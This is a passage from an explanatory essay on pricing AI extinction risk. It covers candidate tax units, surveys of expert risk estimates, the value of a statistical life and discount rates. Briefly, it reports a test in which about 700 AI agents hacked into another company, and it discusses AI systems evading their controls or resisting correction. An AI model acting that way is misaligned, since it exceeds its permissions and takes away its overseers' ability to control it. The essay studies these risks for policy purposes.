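Faivre and Cen call size thresholds brittle because firms would restructure to stay just under them. A charge on every computing operation would have no cutoff, but it would apply equally to AI and weather forecasting. It would also ignore safeguards, so two developers who used the same compute would owe the same amount even if one had spent a year on safety and the other none. Faivre and Cen discuss lower rates for systems that do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that firms might pass the tests while changing little about the underlying risk.

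**Chips** are easier to count than operations because few factories make them. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, would need almost 8,000 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A developer therefore needs thousands of chips and cannot easily hide the purchase. But a buyer pays a charge on a chip once, before anyone knows whether it will be used to train a frontier model or render films.

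**Tokens** are the fragments of words that language models read and write, and AI companies already bill for them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge at the point of sale, which at a 10 per cent rate would raise 10 cents on $1 of tokens. They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations because a company might improve its model to write the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations. Those tokens would still replace the same amount of human work, but a tax on operations would fall by half.

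Tokens are an imperfect unit. Irwin and colleagues note that the number of tokens in a sentence varies by model and language, that companies could under-report their counts, and that a firm running its own copy of an open model sells no tokens. They would therefore set separate tax rates for families of models and have the cloud companies audit the counts. They would also tax only final consumption, so a firm that replaced its accountants with AI bought from another firm would apparently owe nothing, although replacing workers is the harm they want to offset.

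Irwin and colleagues aim their tax at lost work, falling public revenue and lost influence. Token sales would be a poor measure of extinction risk, because they leave out the tokens that AI companies use themselves. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company during a test in the summer of 2026. Because this was a test, no customer had bought the tokens the agents used.

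**A model release** has the same gap, since a model can do damage before its developer releases it. Releases also aren't interchangeable, as tonnes of carbon dioxide are. One release may be a small update to a translation program, while another may let anyone copy a dangerous system, which then can't be recalled.

The remaining candidate for a unit is **a percentage point of extinction risk**. It fits the damage perfectly, because two activities that each add one point are equally bad by definition, and small risks add up almost exactly (two independent risks of 1 per cent make 1.99 per cent). But charging by the point would be like billing a power station for fractions of a degree without knowing how much warming coal causes. An analyst could still use the unit to estimate the benefit of a one-point cut in risk. A tax office would also need something it could meter, and an estimate of how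 much risk each metered unit adds.

### What people answer when researchers ask them

Nobody has measured that rate of exchange, so analysts have turned to opinion about the total. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, led the best-known survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In 2023 her team surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one version of the extinction question in full. That version asked, without setting a deadline, how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

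AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 of them. The median answer to the same general question had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the respondents answered 1 per cent or below and another quarter answered 25 per cent or above. The middle half of the answers therefore spans a factor of 25, compared with a factor of three for Charney's range for climate sensitivity.

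These answers depend on who replies and how the question is worded. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked when every occupation could be automated, the date moved to 2098. Nine in ten of those invited did not reply, and Portfolio reports that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. At a public event at Harvard, an audience that had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk gave a mean of 50.5 per cent in answer to a slightly altered version of the question.

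Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a complaint that the survey question's wording promotes the idea of an existential threat. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, saying that misunderstandings make the survey seem less robust than it is. A bigger problem for anyone setting a price is that the question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, in which people are still alive. A respondent who answers 10 per cent may mean 9 percentage points for one outcome and 1 for the other.

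In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more demanding method. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-range questions, and paid them to change each other's minds over a period of months. The organisers defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Few participants changed their estimates during the tournament.

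In past research, trained generalists have often predicted better than specialists, which is a reason to favour the superforecasters. But the institute later found that the superforecasters in the tournament had put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at only 2.3 per cent, and the experts at 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters more so, though a person can misjudge AI's progress in mathematics and still be right about extinction.

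The institute's newer panels question the same people repeatedly and score their answers as events unfold. In late spring 2026 they included a question on the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's people, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Insider.gr (2026). To use the answers in a price for extinction, one would also have to estimate how often such a catastrophe goes on to kill everyone.

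Estimates from individuals are harder still to combine. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three from September 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10 per cent within ten years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 per cent with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates or slows development. An average of the three would be meaningless because their periods and conditions differ. Even a single estimate can change when it is summarised. In the summary at the top of the L.A. Times article, Hubinger's "within the next decade" became "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

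*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts survey question. Their answers agreed with the human median, but the models learned from human writing, presumably including articles about that survey, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

### Models built from parts

An analyst can break the risk into steps instead of asking for one number. The steps might be whether anyone builds a system with dangerous abilities, whether it escapes control and whether people fail to stop it. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates treated the probability of each step as uncertain, often across several orders of magnitude, and multiplied the probabilities together. The main estimate was a 1.6 per cent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The paper was entered in a contest whose organisers had treated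 7 to 35 per cent as the plausible range.

Part of that gap comes from how the model averages. Suppose two models of the risk seem equally credible, one giving 10 per cent and the other 0.1 per cent. Their ordinary mean is 5.05 per cent, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1 per cent. Bates favours geometric means and warns that "means are misleading" here, because a few very high possibilities can dominate them. That warning is sensible for someone who wants to know what sort of world we probably live in, but a price should use the ordinary mean. If the loss is fixed, expected damage is proportional to the probability, so the high possibilities should count for as much as they do in the ordinary mean. The small chance of very high climate sensitivity has so much influence on the SCC for the same reason.

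Analysts can tie such a model to data when the harm is smaller and more frequent. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has modelled cyberattacks by estimating the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much each success costs. It then uses AI systems' scores on hacking benchmarks to judge how much AI raises each figure. Insurers and police forces have records of the baseline, so later evidence can show that the model is wrong. Analysts can learn much less about extinction from a benchmark score, because no one knows which score on which test corresponds to a given chance of losing control of AI.

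### From a total risk to one training run

Suppose that the world's training compute totals 10²⁸ operations and carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction. A run of 10²⁶ operations is a hundredth of that total, so on average it carries a 0.05 per cent risk. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates.

| Estimate | Outcome | Total risk | Average for a 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | 0.1% |
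| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 0.05% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.03% |
| Bates | Catastrophe from out-of-control AI | 1.6% | 0.016% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.0038% |

The top figure is 26 times the bottom one, so taxes based on them would differ by the same factor. The divisor is also wrong, because a risk that runs to 2100 should be divided by all the training done by then. If that total turned out to be 10³¹ operations, every figure in the last column would be a thousand times too high.

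Even with the right divisor, the average risk per operation may differ from the risk added by one more operation. If the 10²⁸ operations were split into a hundred equal runs, each run might add 0.05 percentage points of risk, just as a hundred equal batches of carbon dioxide would each add about the same warming. Or 99 runs might be harmless while one produces a system that escapes control and accounts for the whole 5 per cent. A charge at the average rate would then be too high for the 99 developers of harmless runs, while the other developer would pay only a hundredth of the expected damage.

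If nobody could tell beforehand which runs were riskier, 0.05 per cent would still be the best estimate for each. But people can tell to some degree, and many suspect that a threshold exists. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees mostly expected AI agents to grow gradually from assistants into autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would follow, with academics more sceptical of an intelligence explosion than people at the leading companies. If the risk is concentrated at that threshold, the run that crosses it matters far more than the hundred before it, and a flat rate per operation cannot reflect the difference.

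Competition can also stop the marginal effects of separate runs from adding up to the total risk. Suppose two companies are a month apart in building the same dangerous system. If one stops, the other builds it anyway, so the marginal effect of either run is close to zero, even though the two together carry the full 5 per cent. This doesn't happen with two power stations, because each adds its warming whatever the other does.

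### The case against using the probabilities at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should set all such figures aside. They say a forecaster who wants the state to act on a probability has to justify it to people who disagree. Insurers can base their probabilities on past accidents, but human extinction by AI resembles nothing that has happened before, and there is no trusted theory from which to deduce its probability. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and in the tournament the most worried quarter of AI experts gave estimates of 12 per cent or more, while the least worried quarter of superforecasters gave estimates near zero.

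A good track record does not show that a forecaster's estimates of very small risks are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Telling from their scores which one is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. A forecaster who rates every one-in-a-million risk at one in a hundred can therefore keep an excellent record for a lifetime. Underestimating a risk is easier to catch, because a single event that the forecaster had called impossible ruins the score, so forecasters have a reason to lean high. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

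Some people who take the risk seriously concede much of this. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called a 10 per cent chance within a decade not unreasonable. In the same interview he said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes the related complaint that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. A 10 per cent forecast of extinction barely meets that standard, because it also implies that people will probably still be here at the deadline.

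Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone who takes a position on AI policy is using a probability, stated or not. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader reasonably objected beneath their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That settles the matter only for readers who see AI development as a private activity that the state would be interfering with, because those who see its risks as an externality will put the burden on the companies.

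Another defence is that the exact probability hardly matters. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay says that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction call for much the same response, which is to try to cut the risk by several orders of magnitude. This is reasonable for deciding whether to act, but it doesn't help to set a price, which is proportional to the probability and would be more than eight times as high at 17 per cent as at 2 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore stronger against a charge per unit than against safety rules that would make sense at any probability in that range.

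A second reader of their essay pointed out that AI risk has no natural baseline, a problem that better forecasting would not solve. Climate modellers can measure everything against a world without climate policy. There is no obvious equivalent for AI development without safety work, because companies work on controlling their systems anyway, since a product that ignores instructions doesn't sell. A forecaster who puts the risk at 1 per cent may therefore mean that the danger is small, or that it is large but she expects governments to deal with it, and these two meanings would support very different prices.

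### What could anchor an estimate

Asteroid risk illustrates the evidence needed to estimate the probability of an event that no human has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and that frequency falls with size in a regular way, so they can extrapolate to impacts large enough to threaten everyone. Physics and data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how much dust would darken the sky long enough to end farming worldwide.

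AI has incidents, but no established relationship that would let analysts extrapolate from them to a catastrophe. Suppose analysts collected every accident and found that those ten times as deadly happened a fifth as often. There are eight tenfold steps between an accident that kills 80 people and one that kills 8 billion, so the larger accident would be about 390,000 times rarer. If the true ratio were a third, it would be about 6,600 times rarer. These estimates differ by a factor of 60, and analysts could not tell from a short record of small accidents which ratio was right. There is also no reason to think the ratio would stay constant, since an AI that can resist correction may fail in ways that weaker systems never do.

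Tests could still show how misbehaviour changes with ability over the range tested. A developer can run models of increasing ability through the same simulated tasks and count how often each one evades its controls. This would relate ability to evasion as toxicology relates dose to response, and other laboratories could repeat the tests. Inferring the risk of extinction from the results would still require judgement, but disagreement about that step is easier to examine than disagreement about a single estimate of the whole risk.

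Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of milestones and economic effects, which come due soon enough for people to check. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has collected a forecast that comes close to the subject. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. That figure applies only if governments and companies add no further safeguards. If they do add some and the harm doesn't occur, nobody will know whether the forecast was wrong or the safeguards worked.

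## How future deaths are valued

At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, the million deaths in the MIT forecast would be valued at $10 trillion, a hundred times the forecast's monetary threshold of $100 billion. Deaths are also the largest component of the newest official estimates of the social cost of carbon, so a price can depend heavily on how analysts value them.

### Wage studies and surveys

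Reductions in the risk of death have no direct market price, so economists infer one from people's choices, mostly about work. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more a year. Ten thousand people in the riskier job would together earn an extra $10 million a year, and the extra risk would kill an average of one of them a year. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is therefore $10 million.

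Dangerous jobs often pay badly because people with better prospects avoid them, so researchers use statistical methods to compare workers with similar education, experience and industry. The result still depends on whether workers know the risks they run. People who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than others do, in which case their wages understate what others would pay for safety.

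Surveys can include people who have no job. A researcher might ask what someone would pay to cut their chance of dying this year from 5 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. But people find such small numbers hard to judge. Someone might offer $50 for a cut of 1 in 100,000 and $60 for a cut of 2 in 100,000. The first answer implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $5 million, and the second implies $3 million.

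The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) starts from a value of a statistical life of $4.8 million in 1990 dollars, based on 26 older studies, mostly of wages. After adjusting for inflation and income growth, EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) uses $10.05 million for an American death in 2020.

### Carrying the value to other years and countries

Many countries have few good VSL studies, and nobody can survey the people of 2100. Analysts therefore take a value from one place and time and scale it by income:

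$$\text{VSL}_{\text{new}} = \text{VSL}_{\text{base}} \times \left(\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{base}}}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

$Y$ is income per person and $\varepsilon$ is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, people at every income level give up the same share of their income for the same cut in risk.

If the US VSL is $10 million today and income grows by 1.5 per cent a year, income will be 3.29 times as high after 80 years. With an elasticity of 1, the VSL will then be about $33 million. Discounted to today, that is $6.7 million at 2 per cent a year, or $0.66 million at 5 per cent. The table gives results for other elasticities, along with the value today in a country with a tenth of US income.

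| Elasticity | US value in 80 years | Worth today at 2% | Worth today at 5% | Value today at a tenth of US income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $16 million | $3.3 million | $0.32 million | $4.0 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $6.7 million | $0.66 million | $1.0 million |
| 1.7 | $76 million | $15.5 million | $1.5 million | $0.2 million |

A higher elasticity gives more weight to the deaths of richer people in the future and less to the deaths of poorer people today. An analyst who picks a low elasticity to value deaths in rich and poor countries more equally will also lower the value of preventing deaths in 2100, unless she uses one elasticity across countries and another over time.

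### Deaths and temperature in 40 countries

*Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* (Carleton, Jina and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of how warming affects death rates. The researchers collected local death records from 40 countries with 38 per cent of the world's people, and compared death rates in the same place in hotter and cooler years. Very cold and very hot days raised death rates, especially among people aged 65 and over. Temperature did less harm in richer places, and heat did less harm in places that were usually hot. The researchers used these patterns to predict death rates in 24,378 regions covering the whole world, including those without death records.

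Under very high emissions, warming would cause 221 extra deaths per 100,000 people in 2100 if nobody grew richer or adapted. Income growth removes 117 of these and adaptation to heat removes 31, which leaves 73. The older FUND model gave 0.33, based on data from 20 cities, mostly in rich and temperate countries. Much of the new estimate depends on the protection that comes with income, for which the evidence is weaker. That evidence comes from comparing rich places with poor ones, which may differ in other ways, and Carleton and colleagues describe the link between income and protection only as an association.

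Adaptation also costs money, but nobody can list every air conditioner and every afternoon spent indoors, so the team inferred the cost from behaviour. People in Seattle are less well protected from heat than people in Houston, though they would be equally protected if protection were free. The model assumes that people keep buying protection until the last bit costs what it is worth to them, which is the VSL multiplied by the risk of death it removes. Adding up these costs as the climate warms gives the equivalent of another 12 deaths per 100,000. The total, about 85 deaths per 100,000, is worth 3.2 per cent of world output in 2100.

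The harm varies widely from place to place. Death rates rise by 17 per cent in Accra and fall by 8 per cent in London, where winters become milder. The loss is 27.5 per cent of output in Pakistan and 1 per cent in the United States, where almost all of it is spending on protection.

For one tonne emitted in 2020, deaths and adaptation add $36.60 to the SCC under very high emissions and $17.10 under moderate emissions, at a 2 per cent discount rate. The version of the study later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* has the same $36.60 figure. The middle half of the range for that figure runs from a gain of $7.80 to a loss of $73, so there is more than a one-in-four chance that the tonne does more good than harm, by preventing deaths from cold. The VSL is also uncertain. The team used $10.95 million, but also tested $2.39 million, which the economists Orley Ashenfelter and Michael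 Greenstone derived from US states' decisions to raise speed limits, which saved time but led to more deaths. The lower value cuts the result by more than three-quarters, because the VSL multiplies both the deaths and the adaptation costs.

### Tonnes per death

*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) reports deaths before converting them into money. Bressler added a death-rate formula to the 2016 version of DICE and found that every extra 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 causes one extra death by 2100. That is about what three and a half Americans emit in their lifetimes. The model projects 83 million extra deaths by 2100 in a scenario where the world warms by 4.1 °C.

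The result depends heavily on that baseline because deaths climb steeply once warming passes 2 °C. They stay near 100,000 a year below that point and exceed 4 million a year at 4 °C. If the world holds warming to 2.4 °C, it takes 9,318 tonnes to cause one death.

Adding deaths to the model raised the SCC from $37 to $258 a tonne, with a range from minus $69 to $545. Bressler reached the $258 figure by valuing each lost year of life at four times the world's average yearly consumption per person, or about $48,000. If a lost year is valued at just the average consumption, the SCC is $135, and at 16 times the average it is $789.

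This looks far above Carleton and colleagues' $36.60, but Bressler built his formula from only three studies, including a 2019 version of their paper. The two papers therefore share some evidence, and much of the gap comes from how they value deaths. The 2019 version put the cost of deaths at $38 a tonne, but at $149 when it gave every death in the world the same value, as Bressler does.

### Deaths in EPA's 2023 estimate

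EPA's 2023 report averaged three damage modules, two of which show deaths separately. One, from the Climate Impact Lab, uses Carleton and colleagues' work on deaths, and the other, GIVE, uses pooled health studies. The figures here are for a tonne emitted in 2030, at a near-term discount rate of 2 per cent.

| Damage module | Health | All damage | Health share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Impact Lab | $179 | $233 | 77% |
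| GIVE | $104 | $219 | 47% |

The health figures cover deaths from heat and cold, and leave out illness and deaths from wildfire smoke, storms and malaria. Deaths accounted for little of the damage in older models, about 3 per cent in FUND and under 5 per cent in the 2016 version of DICE, according to Bressler.

Carleton and colleagues' research yields $17 a tonne in one calculation and $179 in another, by EPA. Both use the same relation between temperature and death, but EPA priced a later tonne, did not reduce the value of deaths at older ages, let its discount rate fall over time and allowed for risk.

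### Lives or life-years

Heat kills mostly old people, so it matters whether an analyst counts deaths or years of life lost. Suppose the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million for someone with 40 years left to live. Each year is then worth $250,000, so the death of someone with 10 years left is valued at $2.5 million, and the death of a child with 75 years left at almost $19 million.

Carleton and colleagues prefer life-years because standard economic reasoning implies that the value of a lost life varies with age. Counting life-years lowers the cost per tonne from $65.10 to $36.60 under very high emissions, but raises it from $14.90 to $17.10 under moderate emissions. The increase probably occurs because the people saved by milder winters are also mostly old, so counting life-years reduces the value of saving them too.

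The usual objection to valuing deaths by years of life lost is that an old person's death is no less of a wrong than a young person's. EPA drew criticism when it considered values that differ by age, and its 2023 report uses one average value for each country. A more technical objection is that the value of a statistical life (VSL) is supposed to reflect what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, and someone with ten years left might pay more than a quarter of what someone with forty would. She may have more savings and fewer other uses for them. Wage studies can't settle this because most people over 65 have stopped working.

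### One value for the world or one for each country

EPA sets other countries' VSLs in proportion to their income. In a country with a tenth of US income, ten deaths add as much to the total as one American death. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, objected that this "basically puts a higher value on richer lives".

EPA replies that the figure estimates what an average resident would pay, not what a life there is worth. Its cost-benefit analysis tests whether the people who gain from a policy could fully compensate the people who lose, and the test works only if it values each person's gains and losses at what that person would pay. A VSL of $10 million would imply that a person who earns $1,000 a year would pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, which that person could not do. The agency's Science Advisory Board adds that using a higher value than a poor group would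 choose for itself can leave the group worse off.

The board's point is sound when poor people pay for their own protection. A rule that makes a village spend money on cleaner air when it would rather buy food leaves the village worse off. But Americans bear most of the cost of cutting carbon in the United States, and a family in Ghana gives up little or nothing. The family might still prefer cash to a cooler climate, but nobody is offering the cash, and EPA's test requires only that compensation be possible.

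Bressler argues for one value for everyone. He points out that no national government values its richer citizens' lives above its poorer citizens' in cost-benefit analysis, and he applies the same rule to the world. EPA does use one value for all Americans, but its advisory board calls such an average a short cut and says the correct method would use each person's own value. A consistent defender of scaling by income would therefore have to count a poor American's death for less than a rich American's, which US agencies do not do. Shimberg (2023), in a student essay at Yale, notes that EPA's use of values that vary with income broke with its past practice on carbon.

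A single value set at the world average would count an American's death from heat for much less than the same person's death from soot, which EPA values at the full US figure. EPA gives consistency between the two as one reason for its choice. The choice makes a large difference to Carleton and colleagues' estimates. With values scaled to income, they range from $15 to $65 a tonne depending on the scenario, and with one world value they range from $46 to $144. Equity weights, which count a dollar lost by a poor person for more than a dollar lost by a rich one, are another way to correct for unequal incomes.

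Anyone who objects to placing a lower value on the deaths of today's poor has the same reason to question why a death in 80 years should count for $33 million only because people will be richer by then. If the value stayed at $10 million, that death would be worth $2.1 million today, discounted at 2 per cent, less than a third of the $6.7 million in the example.

### Values for much richer people

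Researchers measure the income elasticity among people alive now, then apply it to future people who may have several times their income. Carleton and colleagues report that EPA has considered values from 0.1 to 1.7, with central recommendations of 0.7 and 1.1. They use 1 themselves, as EPA's 2023 report does for other countries.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a value of about 1 or more. In Carleton and colleagues' model, the VSL is

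$$\text{VSL} = \frac{u(x)}{(1-f)\,u'(x)}$$

where $u(x)$ is the wellbeing a person gets from consuming $x$, $u'(x)$ is the wellbeing from one more dollar, and $f$ is the chance of death. The top of the fraction is what the person would lose by dying, and the bottom turns it into dollars. If doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them, the VSL doubles for that reason alone. It rises further because a richer life has more wellbeing to lose. US health spending fits this pattern, having grown from about 5 per cent of national income in 1960 to over 17 per cent, though higher prices and wider insurance explain part of that.

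This doesn't show that the pattern will continue. One of EPA's peer reviewers, the economist Karen Fisher-Vanden, wrote that estimates of far-future damage are very likely to be wrong, in a direction that is hard to judge, partly because preferences will be very different in a world with climate change. EPA (2023) replied that it had expanded its discussion of adaptation and future scenarios, which does not answer the point about preferences.

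The uncertainty matters because about two-thirds of the discounted damage in Carleton and colleagues' main estimate falls after 2100. If incomes grow at 1.5 per cent a year and the discount rate is 2 per cent, the VSL grows faster than the discount rate at any income elasticity above about 1.33. A death in 2300 would then count for more today than a death this year, and the SCC would depend mainly on the year in which the analyst stops counting damages.

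### Valuing deaths from AI

The VSL suits harms that spread small risks of death over many people who will exist in any case. Suppose a hospital system uses AI to decide which patients to see first, and its errors add a 1-in-100,000 chance of death for each of 10 million patients. The expected toll is 100 deaths, worth $1 billion at $10 million each, or $100 per patient. An analyst could use the same method for self-driving car crashes or cyberattacks that shut down hospitals. Bressler recommends publishing the expected number of deaths, undiscounted, next to the money value so that readers can apply their own values, which would work equally well for harms from AI.

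The value of a statistical life (VSL) cannot be used to price extinction. EPA cites US government guidance that the VSL applies only to small risks, and a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies is not a small risk to each person. The VSL also covers only the people who face the risk, so it gives no value to people who would never be born. Bressler's model does count those missing lives as a loss, but through its formula for total welfare rather than the VSL.

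Even for small risks, AI could change how the VSL is projected to later years. If AI raised income growth from 1.5 to 5 per cent a year for 80 years, a VSL of $10 million would become almost $500 million with an income elasticity of 1. At a 2 per cent discount rate, that would be worth $102 million today, 15 times the figure under ordinary growth. With an elasticity of 0.4, it would be worth $9.8 million today. The choice between these elasticities changes the present value by a factor of two under ordinary growth, but would change it by a factor of ten under the faster growth. A discount rate that rises with growth would offset much of the increase in value, but would leave the tenfold difference between the two elasticities unchanged.

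Average income may also become a poor guide to what most people would pay. Suppose ten people each earn $50,000. If AI raises one person's income to $1 million and the other nine incomes stay the same, the average rises to $145,000. With an elasticity of 1, the formula would nearly triple the value of every death in the group, although nine of the ten could pay no more for their safety than before.

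## Choosing a discount rate: Stern against Nordhaus

In October 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a report on climate change commissioned by the British government. The Stern Review called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions, while most economic models, including William Nordhaus's DICE, favoured a slow start. Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that Stern's conclusion depended decisively on discounting the future at an unusually low rate. Stern's rate was about 1.4 per cent a year and Nordhaus's about 5.5 per cent, because they put different numbers into the same formula.

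### The Ramsey rule

The formula comes from a 1928 paper by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, and starts from the idea that an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Economists usually assume that each 1 per cent rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra dollar by about η per cent. Someone who consumes twice as much as someone else gets half as much wellbeing from the dollar if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. In symbols, the wellbeing from one more dollar is $c^{-\eta}$, where $c$ is consumption.

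Now compare a dollar today with a dollar in $t$ years. If consumption per person grows at rate $g$, people will by then consume $c_0e^{gt}$, where $c_0$ is consumption today. The later dollar therefore adds less wellbeing. A planner may also mark down later wellbeing itself, at the pure rate of time preference ρ. The value of the later dollar divided by the value of today's dollar is

$$\frac{e^{-\rho t}\,(c_0e^{gt})^{-\eta}}{c_0^{-\eta}} = e^{-(\rho+\eta g)t}$$

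A discount rate of $r$ shrinks a dollar by $e^{-rt}$ over the same period, so

$$r = \rho + \eta g$$

This is the Ramsey rule. The first term discounts for when people live, and the second for how rich they will be. The second term would remain even if the planner cared equally about every generation, because taking a dollar from a poor person to give one to somebody several times richer would still be wasteful.

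| | Stern (2006) | Nordhaus (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure rate of time preference, ρ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| η | 1 | 2 |
| Growth, $g$ | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate, $r$ | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years | $249,000 | $4,700 |

Stern would spend up to 53 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same damage. Most of the gap between their discount rates comes from η and growth, which account for 2.7 of the 4.1 percentage points. The other 1.4 points come from ρ, so the dispute is only partly about whether future generations matter equally, although people often describe it that way. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's ρ and kept his other numbers, his rate would have been 4.1 per cent and he would have valued the damage at $18,000, still far below Stern's figure.

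### The two prices and the two policies

In *Accounting for well-being* (2006), the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta reported that Stern's central estimate of the damage was about $310 per ton of carbon, and Nordhaus's about $13. Per tonne of carbon dioxide, that is roughly $85 and $3.50. The $13 came from an earlier version of DICE, in which ρ started at 3 per cent and fell to about 1 per cent over 300 years, and η was 1. When Nordhaus put Stern's ρ into that model, the figure rose to $150 per ton of carbon. A more severe worst case raised it to $400, above Stern's estimate. The 2007 version, with the values in the table, gave a 2015 price of about $35 per ton of carbon, or just under $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

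The earlier toy calculation, which divides $0.35 by the gap between the discount rate and growth, gives a similar spread. Nordhaus's gap of 3.5 percentage points gives $10, and Stern's gap of 0.1 points gives $350. Counting only the first 200 years of damage reduces Stern's figure to $63, so more than four-fifths of the $350 comes from harm to people living more than two centuries from now.

Their policies differed as much as their prices. Stern wanted to hold greenhouse gases at the equivalent of about 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, when the level was already about 430. That meant cutting emissions by about 3 per cent a year, starting almost immediately, which he estimated would cost 1 per cent of world output a year. Nordhaus recommended a carbon price that started low and rose over the decades. He expected later generations to be much richer, and thought it fairer and more efficient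 to invest first in machinery and education and pay for most of the emission cuts later.

In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman reduced the choice to one line. Suppose the world can give up 1 per cent of output now to avoid losing 5 per cent of output in a century. The benefit for each dollar of cost is

$$5\,e^{100(g-r)}$$

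At Stern's values the benefit is $4.50, so the policy is a bargain. Weitzman guessed that most economists would choose about 2 per cent for ρ, 2 for η and 2 per cent for growth, which makes the discount rate 6 per cent. The benefit is then about 10 cents and the policy is a waste of money. He also noted that when η is 1, the gap between the discount rate and growth equals ρ. Faster growth makes future people richer, so a dollar of damage to them is discounted more heavily, but they also lose more dollars when the damage is a fixed share of income, and the two effects cancel. Stern's answer would therefore hardly have changed if he had assumed growth of 3 per cent instead of 1.3.

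### Should the rate come from ethics or from markets?

Stern argued for a ρ close to zero because a person's date of birth is no reason to count her wellbeing for less. He discounted future wellbeing only for the chance that humanity will have died out and the person will never exist, which he set at 0.1 per cent a year. Broome sees such choices as moral ones, and thinks the hostile reactions to Stern revealed that some economists believe their subject is independent of ethics.

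Nordhaus based his discount rate on the return on capital. If investments return 5.5 per cent a year, $4,700 invested today becomes $1 million in a century. Investing $249,000 on behalf of the victims would then give them about $53 million, far more than the $1 million of damage they would avoid if the same sum were spent on prevention. The argument is strong if somebody makes the investment and maintains it for the whole century. If the present generation rejects the climate policy and spends the money on itself, the victims get neither the cooler climate nor the fund.

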